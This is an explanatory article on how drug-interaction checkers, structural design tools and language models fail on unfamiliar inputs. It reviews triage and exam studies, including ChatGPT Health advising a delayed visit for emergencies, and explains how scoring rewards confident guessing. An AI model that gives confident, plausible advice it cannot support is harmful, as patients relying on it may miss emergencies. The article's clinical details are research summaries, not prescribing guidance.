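# How AI safety checks fail on unfamiliar inputs, in medicine and structural engineering

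## What the two checks involve and what makes an input unfamiliar

A medication interaction check asks whether one of a patient's medicines will change the effect or level of another. A structural design approval asks whether a building or bridge will stand up and stay usable if built as drawn. Software has done parts of both jobs for decades, and more recently people have begun to put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Any of these systems can return a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. The risk is greatest when the patient or structure differs from the cases its developers used to build and test the system.

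### Checking a prescription

Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy*, which governs a widely used American database, defines a drug interaction as a clinically meaningful change in a patient's exposure or response to a drug caused by taking another drug with it. Some interactions change exposure, the amount of the drug in the body, because one drug alters how the body absorbs, breaks down or removes the other. In others, the amounts stay the same but the drugs' effects add up. For example, warfarin slows blood clotting, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen weaken the platelets that plug a wound, so a patient taking both bleeds more easily.

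A yes or no is of little use to a prescriber. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) lists ten items that a good record of an interaction should include: the drugs involved, the clinical consequences, the seriousness, a short classification (from "avoid" down to "no special precautions"), the recommended action, the mechanism, the factors that modify the risk, the evidence, how often patients receive the combination, and how often those patients are harmed. The last two will often have to be recorded as "unknown".

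The modifying factors are easy to overlook and can reverse the advice. With warfarin, the advice depends on whether the painkiller is a tablet or a skin gel, and whether the patient has had an ulcer. A checker also can't always reason from the drug class. Hochheiser and colleagues give the example of taking tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a group of leukaemia drugs, with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Imatinib needs no special precautions, nilotinib needs a risk assessment, and dasatinib should be used only if the benefit outweighs the risk.

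The check should also cover dose and kidney function. The kidneys clear many drugs, so a dose that suits most people can build up in a patient whose kidneys work poorly. *The curse and blessing of abundance*, an analysis of interaction databases, notes that an interaction may be major for patients of a certain age or with a certain illness and minor for others. A full answer therefore covers the drugs, dose, route, type of patient, how severe the harm could be, and what to do about it.

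### Approving a structure

For England and Wales, *The Building Regulations 2010* state the results a building must achieve. It must safely transfer to the ground its own weight (the dead load), the weight added by its use (the imposed load) and the force of the wind. It must not bend or shift the soil enough to destabilise a neighbouring building. Foreseeable ground movement must not impair its stability, and an accident must not cause a disproportionate collapse. Engineers usually show that a design meets these requirements by following the calculations in a code of practice, a published set of rules and formulas for a given material and type of structure.

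The calculation starts with the loads. The *Structural engineers processing checklist*, used for building consents in New Zealand, has boxes for dead, live (imposed), wind and earthquake loads, as well as for slope stability and soils that swell. The engineer then decides how the ground or other members hold each part in place, since a beam that can turn freely at its ends bends more than one with rigidly fixed ends. The next step is to work out the load path, the route by which a force travels from, say, a floor into a beam, a column, a foundation and the soil. The connections are part of that route and often its weakest part, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Understanding structural load paths*.

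A structure has enough strength if its material can bear the force at each point. It can still lack stability, meaning that a member or the whole building can buckle, slide or tip over even though no material has reached its limit. If you press a steel ruler end to end, for example, it bows sideways long before the steel crushes.

A design may also fall outside the code. Engineer-it's *Control strategies for structural design*, an online guide for engineers, tells designers to confirm that their design is within the scope of the codes they use, especially in innovative work. The New Zealand government's *Practice Advisory 2*, on building.govt.nz, warns against assuming that the structural concept is sound in unique or complicated structures. It asks for a short statement of the concept, the load paths and the loading assumptions at the front of the calculations, so that a checker can see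 what the designer intended before a qualified person signs.

### Three kinds of system

In a curated rule database, editors read the evidence and write the entries, and a program looks them up. MedicalDirector's *Drug-Drug Checking* describes software for general practice that compares each new medicine with those already in the patient's record by generic name and drug group. Pharmaceutical Press' *PhP STK and Interactions Checker User Guide* (2026) describes a checker that typically gives a sentence or two on what happens when two drugs interact and what to do about it. Its editors update the content every month. The structural counterpart is a design program that applies a code's formulas to the numbers an engineer types in.

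When a database has no entry for a pair of drugs, its output can look as if the pair is safe. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions* program displays "No Interactions Found" for any pair it does not list. On Drugs.com, a *Drug Interaction Report* with zero results adds that interactions may still exist. Plumb's *What does “No data” mean in the drug interaction checker classifications?* describes a better approach in a veterinary checker, where "No data" marks a pair that the editors have not evaluated or for which no data exist, so users can at least distinguish missing information from safety.

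The lookup can also miss interactions that are already known. *Interactions for combination drugs* (Pharmaceutical Press, 2021) warned users that the publisher's online checkers were wrongly reporting no interactions for products that combine two drugs, such as co-codamol, and told them to check each ingredient separately. The publisher has since fixed the fault.

A model fitted to numerical data is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, rather than a set of entries, and it gives a number for almost any input. To build one, a developer might collect the recipes and measured breaking strengths of several thousand concrete samples, then let a fitting procedure adjust the model until its predictions lie close to the measurements. Predictions outside the range of the data depend on the type of model. A straight line continues at the same slope. A standard random forest, which averages many decision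 trees, cannot predict a strength above the highest in its training data. Neither behaviour comes from the physics of concrete, and the model gives no warning unless the developer has added a check on the input's range.

Large language models are appealing largely because they accept questions in ordinary words, including questions that no editor or developer foresaw. But a model generates text that is likely to follow the question, so it can produce a fluent answer even when its training did not cover the case. Guidance in the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* series tells engineers to treat such a model as an inexperienced junior, but one that is overconfident and, unlike a good junior, unlikely to ask for help. The model may also supply equations that do not exist, so the Institution wants engineers to keep the design code open on the desk.

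Developers now combine these approaches. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports that designs from a group of language-model agents complied with the code in 56.8% of cases without outside checking and in 98.6% when an external verifier was part of the loop. This is a large gain in compliance, but a verifier that applies a code's rules cannot show that the code was written to cover the structure being checked.

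### Unfamiliar inputs, edge cases and ordinary mistakes

An unfamiliar input, technically called an out-of-distribution input, differs from a system's training or test cases in a way that affects the right answer. Every patient and every building is new in some respect, so the definition excludes differences that don't affect the answer, such as the color of a house's curtains.

An edge case is a rare or extreme case in which the usual rule gives the wrong answer. Edge cases and unfamiliar inputs overlap but are not the same. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the system. Warfarin with a painkilling gel is an edge case for the rule "avoid warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers", but it is a familiar input for a database whose editors wrote an entry for the gel.

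Rare values are the simplest source of trouble. Any patient who takes potassium tablets with a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium needs monitoring, and Hochheiser and colleagues chose this combination to show that advice should fit the patient. If the patient's kidneys work at a tenth of the normal rate, an ordinary dose can raise potassium to a level that disturbs the heartbeat. Testing a system on people with healthy kidneys would not show whether it handles this case correctly. In structural engineering, a full grandstand crowd jumping in time to music produces a peak force well above its weight when standing still, but a check on steady loads uses the standing weight.

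An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines common elements in a new way. The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British prescribing reference, lists interactions between pairs of drugs, but not every pair with similar side-effects. Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026) gives the example of paroxetine, an antidepressant that can worsen low blood sodium in elderly patients. Other drugs on the same prescription may also lower sodium, so the prescriber has to add up the risk from separate entries. Engineer-it gives a structural example, Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower block in London. Engineers in 1968 knew about concrete wall panels, tall flats and gas cookers, but they had not properly considered what a gas explosion would do to panels stacked that high. An explosion in a kitchen brought down a whole corner of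 the tower.

Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to spot when context is missing or misleading, because the input itself looks ordinary. Ritonavir and cobicistat, which HIV patients take to boost other drugs, can interact with steroid inhalers and nasal sprays and cause serious side effects, as aidsmap's *HIV treatment and drug-drug interactions* explains. A patient who lists only tablets will leave the spray out. TravelHealthPro's *Checking drug interactions* notes more generally that electronic checkers still depend on the health professional to take a full history.

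Steel beams are an example from structural engineering. A beam held firmly along its length by the floor cannot twist sideways, so it can carry more than the same beam left free. Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs* relays a report to CROSS, a British safety reporting scheme, from an engineer who checked applications for house extensions and similar work. Designers had entered beams as fully restrained, and the beams passed the calculations. When the engineer treated the same beams as free to buckle over their full span, they were inadequate. The engineer was finding at least one incorrect design a week. This is one person's account from one authority, so it doesn't establish a national rate, but it shows how an inadequate beam can pass a correctly performed calculation if the restraint is entered wrongly.

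An ordinary mistake on a familiar input is different. Construction Management's coverage of guidance by Carpenter and Ayres (2014) in *Submission of structural engineering data* mentions a calculation with a span of 3 mm where the designer meant 3 m. It also describes a seven-storey building whose foundation design ignored the overturning effect of the wind. Three-metre spans and seven-storey buildings are familiar, so a routine second look should find these mistakes.

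The border is somewhat blurred, since the wrongly restrained beam also began with a person's mistake. But no rule about plausible values will catch that mistake, because each number is reasonable and only knowledge of the actual floor reveals the problem. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) similarly separates reliability (correct answers when the same problem is run repeatedly) from robustness (the ability to cope with varied loads and supports). The language model it tested, LLaMA-3.3, fell short on both. Running a problem again may expose an occasional slip, but a system that lacks what the case requires can give the same wrong answer every time.

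### How to score a check

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a check flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it passes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drug pairs interact. A check that flags 90 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 90%, and if it passes 855 of the 900 harmless pairs, its specificity is 95%. The share of its warnings that are correct also depends on how common interactions are. Sensitivity and specificity should be read together, because a check can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every case, or 100% specificity by flagging none.

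The reference standard is the database, calculation or expert verdict against which the evaluator scores each output. A textbook beam problem has a correct answer that anyone can derive from mechanics, but databases disagree about which drugs interact. *Similarity and Consistency Assessment of Three Major Online Drug-Drug Interaction Resources* counted 51,481 interacting pairs in the BNF, 38,037 in Thesaurus and 65,446 in Micromedex. Hochheiser and colleagues cite a comparison of three commercial databases in which only 5% of the potential interactions appeared in all three. The same answers could therefore earn quite different scores depending on which database the evaluator used.

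Expert verdicts can themselves be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a paper on software that finds inflammation around the roots of teeth, observes that a study can satisfy every item of a reporting guideline even when its reference standard is just another reading of the same image. The paper cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against examination of the tissue itself, which means that software agreeing perfectly with that label would miss nearly three-quarters of the disease.

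Even with a sound reference standard, a single overall score can hide how a system performs on unfamiliar inputs. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 checks, 2% are unusual, and the system is right in 99% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones.

| | Checks | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 9,800 | 99% | 98 |
| Unusual cases | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 98.2% | 178 |

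Overall accuracy is 98.2%, but 80 of the 178 errors (45%) fall in the unusual 2% of cases. A patient in that group is 40 times as likely to get a wrong answer as a patient outside it. Even if the system got every unusual case wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 97.0%.

The number of errors depends on the mix of cases as well as the system. If the same software is used in a hospital where 4% of cases are unusual, the errors rise to 256, of which 160 come from the unusual group. Evaluators need to report results for each group separately to show this, but *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for judging clinical AI, notes that papers on diagnostic systems frequently omit such subgroup analysis. Even a large overall sample can include too few unusual cases. If 2% of cases are unusual, a random test of 500 would contain about ten of them, too few to reliably distinguish a system that gets 60% of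 unusual cases right from one that gets 80%.

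## Medical tests that vary how familiar the case is

An overall score can hide how a system handles unusual cases, so some researchers deliberately vary how familiar the cases are. A team at Stanford took medical exam questions that language models could mostly answer and altered them. A team at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, checked whether a health chatbot recognised emergencies, including some in which the patient did not yet look very ill. Both teams asked for one specific answer based on a short description of a patient. Checking for drug interactions requires a similar kind of judgment, though neither team tested it.

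### Exam questions with the right answer removed

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions that researchers often use to test language models. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 of its questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, this replaced "Reassurance", so a model could answer correctly only by rejecting all the other options. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 in which "None of the other answers" was now correct.

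The patient's history and symptoms were the same in both versions. The researchers asked six models to reason step by step before choosing an answer, then compared their scores.

| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 18 |
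| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 26 |

The article's text and table differ on which of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini lost 18, 23 and 25 questions. The rows above follow the text. Scimex's news summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, also gives 18 for ChatGPT.

Every model scored lower on the changed questions, and the size of the drop was hard to predict from the original scores. Two models tied at 63 on the original questions, but one lost 6 points and the other lost 23. Llama started at 55 and lost nearly half of that.

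Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that works through the medicine should score about the same on both versions, so a large drop suggests that it was matching patterns instead. This is plausible, but the two versions may not be equally hard. Picking an option that fits is easier than being sure that every option is wrong, so doctors might lose some marks too, and the study had no human comparison group to measure how many. The models may also have seen some of the original questions and answers during training, in which case part of the drop would come from memorised answers that were no longer on the list.

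These objections don't explain the differences between models as well, since all six faced the same change. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had the smallest drops. This gives some reason to expect smaller drops from newer reasoning models. But the researchers did their analysis in March and April 2025, on models that developers have since replaced, so the numbers in the table shouldn't be applied to current systems.

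Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested somewhat later models in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. They gave 21 models 29 clinical cases in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for, Technology Networks reports. The researchers didn't alter any answer options, so their results can't show how these models would perform on questions with "None of the other answers". The results suggest that a good score on a complete case is a weak guide to performance on an incomplete one.

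### Emergencies that look mild at first

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged how urgent a case was (triage). The main test ran from 9 to 11 January.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as blood tests, pulse and a physical examination. They entered each of the 60 descriptions, or vignettes, 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion about the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

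Three doctors had independently set the correct level of urgency for each vignette, using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The paper calls this second half "edge cases", but "borderline cases" is more accurate, since they are difficult because two answers are defensible. The results below are for the vignettes with a single correct level.

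| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Accuracy was lowest for the mildest and most severe cases. The errors in the mildest cases were mostly a nuisance, because ChatGPT Health usually suggested an appointment to someone who could have stayed at home and never sent such a patient to the emergency department. For instance, it rated a 24-year-old's sore throat as too urgent in 13 of 16 runs, but in none when the vignette included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count.

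In 33 of 64 responses about patients who needed emergency care, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, an error that could kill. The 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other five came from the ketoacidosis vignette that included blood results. Without those results, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department every time.

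The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises textbook cases but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness develops. The asthma patient could still talk normally and the ketoacidosis patient could still drink, so neither looked like a textbook emergency.

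This contrast is the study's best evidence about familiarity, but it is indirect because nobody measured how often either kind of case appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI could also have changed the model between the earlier tests and 27 January, when the researchers tested the textbook emergencies.

In the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues, a reviewer objected that two conditions are too few to support a general claim about emergencies. The share of misses does depend on the choice of cases. It falls from 52% to 17% (33 of 192) if the textbook emergencies are included, and it is 16% (5 of 32) for ketoacidosis alone. The reviewer also pointed out that changing the patient's race or sex had little effect on the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

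### Naming the danger and advising a wait

In the fuller asthma vignette, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. He can exhale at about 60% of his personal best speed, his oxygen is a little low, and his carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which means his breathing is no longer clearing it properly. Together, these are signs that his breathing may soon fail.

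One ChatGPT Health explanation called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The supplement to the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues includes several similar explanations, which repeatedly describe the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, the output correctly named the condition, called it early or mild, and said it could get worse. It then described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring and again advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

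A patient would have trouble spotting these errors. The explanation includes real findings and a real danger, so it reads as if someone had considered the risk. A doctor who knew the guidelines could catch the mismatch between the explanation and the advice, but the product is for people who don't know them.

The stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers either. The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and the scores averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even this small gap seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others, because confidence didn't predict which answers were right when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem in a larger group of systems. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high",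 including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots rated too low.

The misleading opinions had a narrower effect than the paper's odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In some runs the patient added a line such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, the recommended level of care changed in 13.3% of responses (32 of 240) with such a statement, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) without one. The odds ratio comes from a statistical model that accounts for the repeated use of each vignette. Some of the added statements were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes, counting those with and without an added statement, were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed an added statement, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

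In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, the added opinions made no significant difference. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 15 of 112 responses with an opinion and 20 of 112 without one. A friend's reassurance can therefore change the rating in a borderline case, but it doesn't explain the missed asthma attacks.

### OpenAI's objection and a partial replication

Brianna Bower, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context.

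The test did rule out follow-up questions. Its prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out, so a tool that fails on a clear, complete description is unlikely to do better in practice. That is a fair point about the quality of the description, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a chatbot that asks an asthma patient for a peak flow reading might get the number that changes the advice.

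Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so they gave the 60 vignettes, without the added opinions or obstacles, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable triage level 81.8% of the time. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts, so it was not unusually weak.

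The researchers then varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. A language model rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice without changing the facts, and a doctor checked the result. When the models answered in ordinary prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also acted as judges and converted the advice to a letter. The table shows how often the six models rated the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies too low.

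| Wording of the vignette | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | 20.8% | 50.0% |

So more natural conditions made the score worse, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's objection were right. But the prose answers were often better than their scores. Every prose answer to the patient-voice vignettes that counted as a miss had received a C, which means a visit within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the advice was typically to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scale has no letter for a same-day visit, so the judges gave this advice the less urgent C.

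About 60% of all prose answers to these patient-voice vignettes gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that stops after one message scores such an answer as if the conversation had ended there.

The format can also change the score in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each model the same question 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter but recommended emergency care all 25 times in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times by letter and 25 times in prose, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats. An earlier version of the paper had argued that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance, but the researchers withdrew that as a general claim after the larger experiment.

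In every format, the models mostly rated the asthma case without objective findings below an emergency. Either they share a real weakness, or the reference standard is too strict. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers for the replication thought a visit within 24 to 48 hours was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Three doctors in the original study, with guidelines to support them, had judged the case an emergency. One dissenting reviewer doesn't settle the matter, but asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so the 52% depends heavily on who is right.

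The replication weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often patients would get bad advice. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the contradictory explanations, because ChatGPT Health wrote those itself. Neither study let a patient answer a question, so neither tested OpenAI's main claim, that conversation would fix the errors. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers OpenAI's later announcement of Health in ChatGPT. Results from January may therefore not describe what users get now.

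### The same cases on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, a platform for doctors, retrieves documents and uses them to write its answers. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on it. OpenEvidence rated 12.5% of the emergencies too low, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. Opinions from friends or family had no significant effect.

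OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies without objective findings, such as blood results, and none with them. ChatGPT Health had missed slightly more emergencies with the same findings than without them (56% against 47%), although that difference could easily be chance. The same findings can therefore help one system and not another, so "give it more data" isn't reliable advice unless that system has been tested.

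OpenEvidence was much more sensitive to emergencies than ChatGPT Health, but it gave too urgent a rating to 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, about the same as ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. Including objective findings reduced OpenEvidence's rate from 78.7% to 57.8%.

OpenEvidence also declined to assign a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for mild cases that lacked objective findings. Declining can be a useful safeguard, but the system never declined in an emergency. It assigned the wrong level in eight (25%) of the 32 emergency prompts that lacked objective findings.

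Jia and colleagues compared two whole products, tested at different times, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Retrieval may have helped, but so may a different underlying model or instructions written for doctors. The only emergencies tested were still asthma and ketoacidosis. A good result on urgency also doesn't show whether the platform gets doses right.

### Why a wrong answer looks right

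Part of the explanation is that language models learn to produce likely text by repeatedly predicting the next word of existing texts. Medical explanations tend to follow a similar form, with a list of findings, the name of a condition and advice on how soon to act. This form appears in a huge number of texts, but the correct advice for a particular unusual combination of findings may appear in very few or none. A model can therefore learn the form much better than the advice.

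The triage results fit this account. ChatGPT Health's wrong answers cited specific findings, followed the requested format and came with about as much confidence as its right ones. But nobody varied the training, so the results can't show that training on likely text was the cause.

One of the peer reviewers suggested that extreme cases are rare in the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to the paper as a possible explanation. It can't fully explain the pattern, since strokes and torn aortas are extreme cases too and ChatGPT Health recognised all of them. If rarity matters, the rare cases are probably emergencies that still look mild. A simpler explanation is that a system that picks a middle level when unsure will be wrong most often at the two ends of the scale, whatever its training data contained.

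Another part of the explanation is shortcut learning, in which a system learns a cue that usually accompanies the right answer rather than whatever makes the answer right. A test made of ordinary cases won't reveal the shortcut, because in those cases the cue and the right answer go together. For example, asthma patients who can speak in full sentences are usually less ill than those who can't, so a system that relies on this cue will often be right. It fails for a patient who can still talk while his carbon dioxide is rising.

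The altered exam questions support this more directly. Bedi and colleagues removed only the wording of the correct option, and accuracy fell in all six models even though the patient was the same. The models' answers must have depended partly on that wording. The experiment doesn't show whether the wording served as a shortcut, a memorised answer or a legitimate aid to reasoning. It also doesn't rule out that the models tend to avoid "none of the others" because it is seldom correct in exams.

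For triage, the evidence for a shortcut comes mainly from the model's written explanations, which may not reflect what determined its answers. A better test would change only the remark about full sentences and see whether the recommendation changed.

One comparison in the study does look like such a test. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk. In another suicide scenario, however, the banner appeared more often with the results (16 of 16) than without them (7 of 16). The irrelevant information changed the output, but a single shortcut, such as treating normal results as a sign that all is well, doesn't explain both changes.

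The way developers score models may also encourage wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common scoring methods reward a guess over "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 70 answers and answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 70. If it guesses at random on the other 30, it scores 77.5 on average and looks better, even though it gives an average of 22.5 wrong answers.

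If a test gives one point for a right answer and subtracts *k* points for a wrong one, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. This is better than the zero it would score by not answering only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. For triage, the penalty for missing an emergency should be much larger than the penalty for an unnecessary appointment.

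Neither experiment tested whether this incentive produced the errors, but both used the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The altered exam gave no credit for declining, and the triage prompt required a letter, which ChatGPT Health supplied all 960 times. Some of its confident wrong answers may therefore come from the test's instructions rather than its training. To separate the two, researchers could tune the same model under two scoring rules, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. They could then allow both versions to decline and compare how often each does so on the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

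## Chatbots used as drug-interaction checkers

Researchers have also asked chatbots whether a patient's drugs interact, and the early results varied widely. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one comparison in which four chatbots were right 47% to 79% of the time when scored against the Micromedex database, and another in which ChatGPT got 39 of 40 interacting pairs right. Results for newer models vary just as widely, at least partly because the studies include different cases and count different things as errors.

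### How a database and a chatbot reach an answer

The editors of a curated database fill in the same fields for each pair of drugs. If they have no information on how soon the harm begins, they leave that field blank. The same question gets the same answer until an editor changes the entry. Most of the studies below use Lexicomp, now called UpToDate LexiDrug, or its grading scale, which runs from A (no interaction) through B (no action needed), C (monitor the patient) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination).

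A chatbot without web search generates its answer from patterns in its training text instead of looking up an entry. This process usually involves some randomness, so the same list of drugs can get a different answer on another try. With web search, the software first queries a search engine and adds the text it finds to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Elsevier's tool for clinicians, ClinicalKey AI, works similarly but searches the publisher's own articles and textbooks.

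A preprint, *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026), compared ClinicalKey AI with LexiDrug on 280 clinically important drug pairs. The two tools agreed on the type of interaction mechanism in over 99% of pairs, but their guidance for prescribers differed a lot.

| | ClinicalKey AI | LexiDrug |
|---|---|---|
| Advised avoiding the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
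| Advised modifying the treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Rated the evidence "high" | 85% | 23.5% |
| Gave a time of onset | 276 pairs | 193 pairs |
| Named an alternative drug | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

According to the preprint, the evidence ratings result from the system treating a detailed article in a good journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few patients. Some of the extra onset times may be estimates, since a language model can infer a time from how the body handles each drug. The researchers counted the alternative drugs but didn't check whether they were suitable.

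The gap in advice was widest for tyrosine kinase inhibitors taken with proton pump inhibitors. ClinicalKey AI often advised avoiding the combination altogether, although Hochheiser and colleagues showed that the right advice differs from one tyrosine kinase inhibitor to the next. ClinicalKey AI identified the mechanism correctly but did not make the distinction between drugs that a prescriber needs.

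### How often a warning is right

*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 simulated patients having a lower wisdom tooth removed. Each patient took a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short course of steroids, along with regular medicines such as blood thinners or antidepressants. The models received the drugs and doses, with kidney or liver warnings where relevant, and had to return one grade from A to X.

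Three experienced oral surgeons set the reference standard. They graded every case separately, could consult three interaction databases, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Grades D and X counted as needing action.

| Model | Same grade as surgeons | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50.6% | 18% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 45.6% | 88% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 41.8% | 98% | 56.7% |
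| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 94% | about 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8% | 100% | 42% |

DeepSeek-Chat ranked first on the study's main measure, the share of identical grades. Yet it missed 41 of the 50 cases that needed action (the percentages imply that there were 50). It still had the highest accuracy, 91.8%, on the simpler question of whether to act, because 450 of the 500 cases needed no action. Answering "no action" for every case would have scored 90%.

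ChatGPT-5 caught 49 of the 50 and wrongly flagged about 195 of the other 450. That makes 244 warnings, of which 20% were right, and 256 all-clears, of which 255 were right. These shares, called predictive values, change with how common real problems are, even if the check stays the same.

If *p* is the share of cases with a real problem, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

- the share of warnings that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*));
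- the share of all-clears that are right is *c*(1 − *p*) / (*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*).

Here are the results for the two models at three levels of *p*. DeepSeek-Chat's warnings don't need a column, since all nine were right.

| Cases needing action | ChatGPT-5, warnings right | ChatGPT-5, all-clears right | DeepSeek-Chat, all-clears right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
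| 50% | 69.4% | 96.6% | 54.9% |

When 5% of cases are dangerous, an all-clear from DeepSeek-Chat is right almost 96% of the time. Since 95% of the cases are harmless anyway, the dentist learns almost nothing from the all-clear, and the model still misses 82% of the dangerous cases. A developer who quoted only the 96% would badly mislead the buyer, even though the figure is true.

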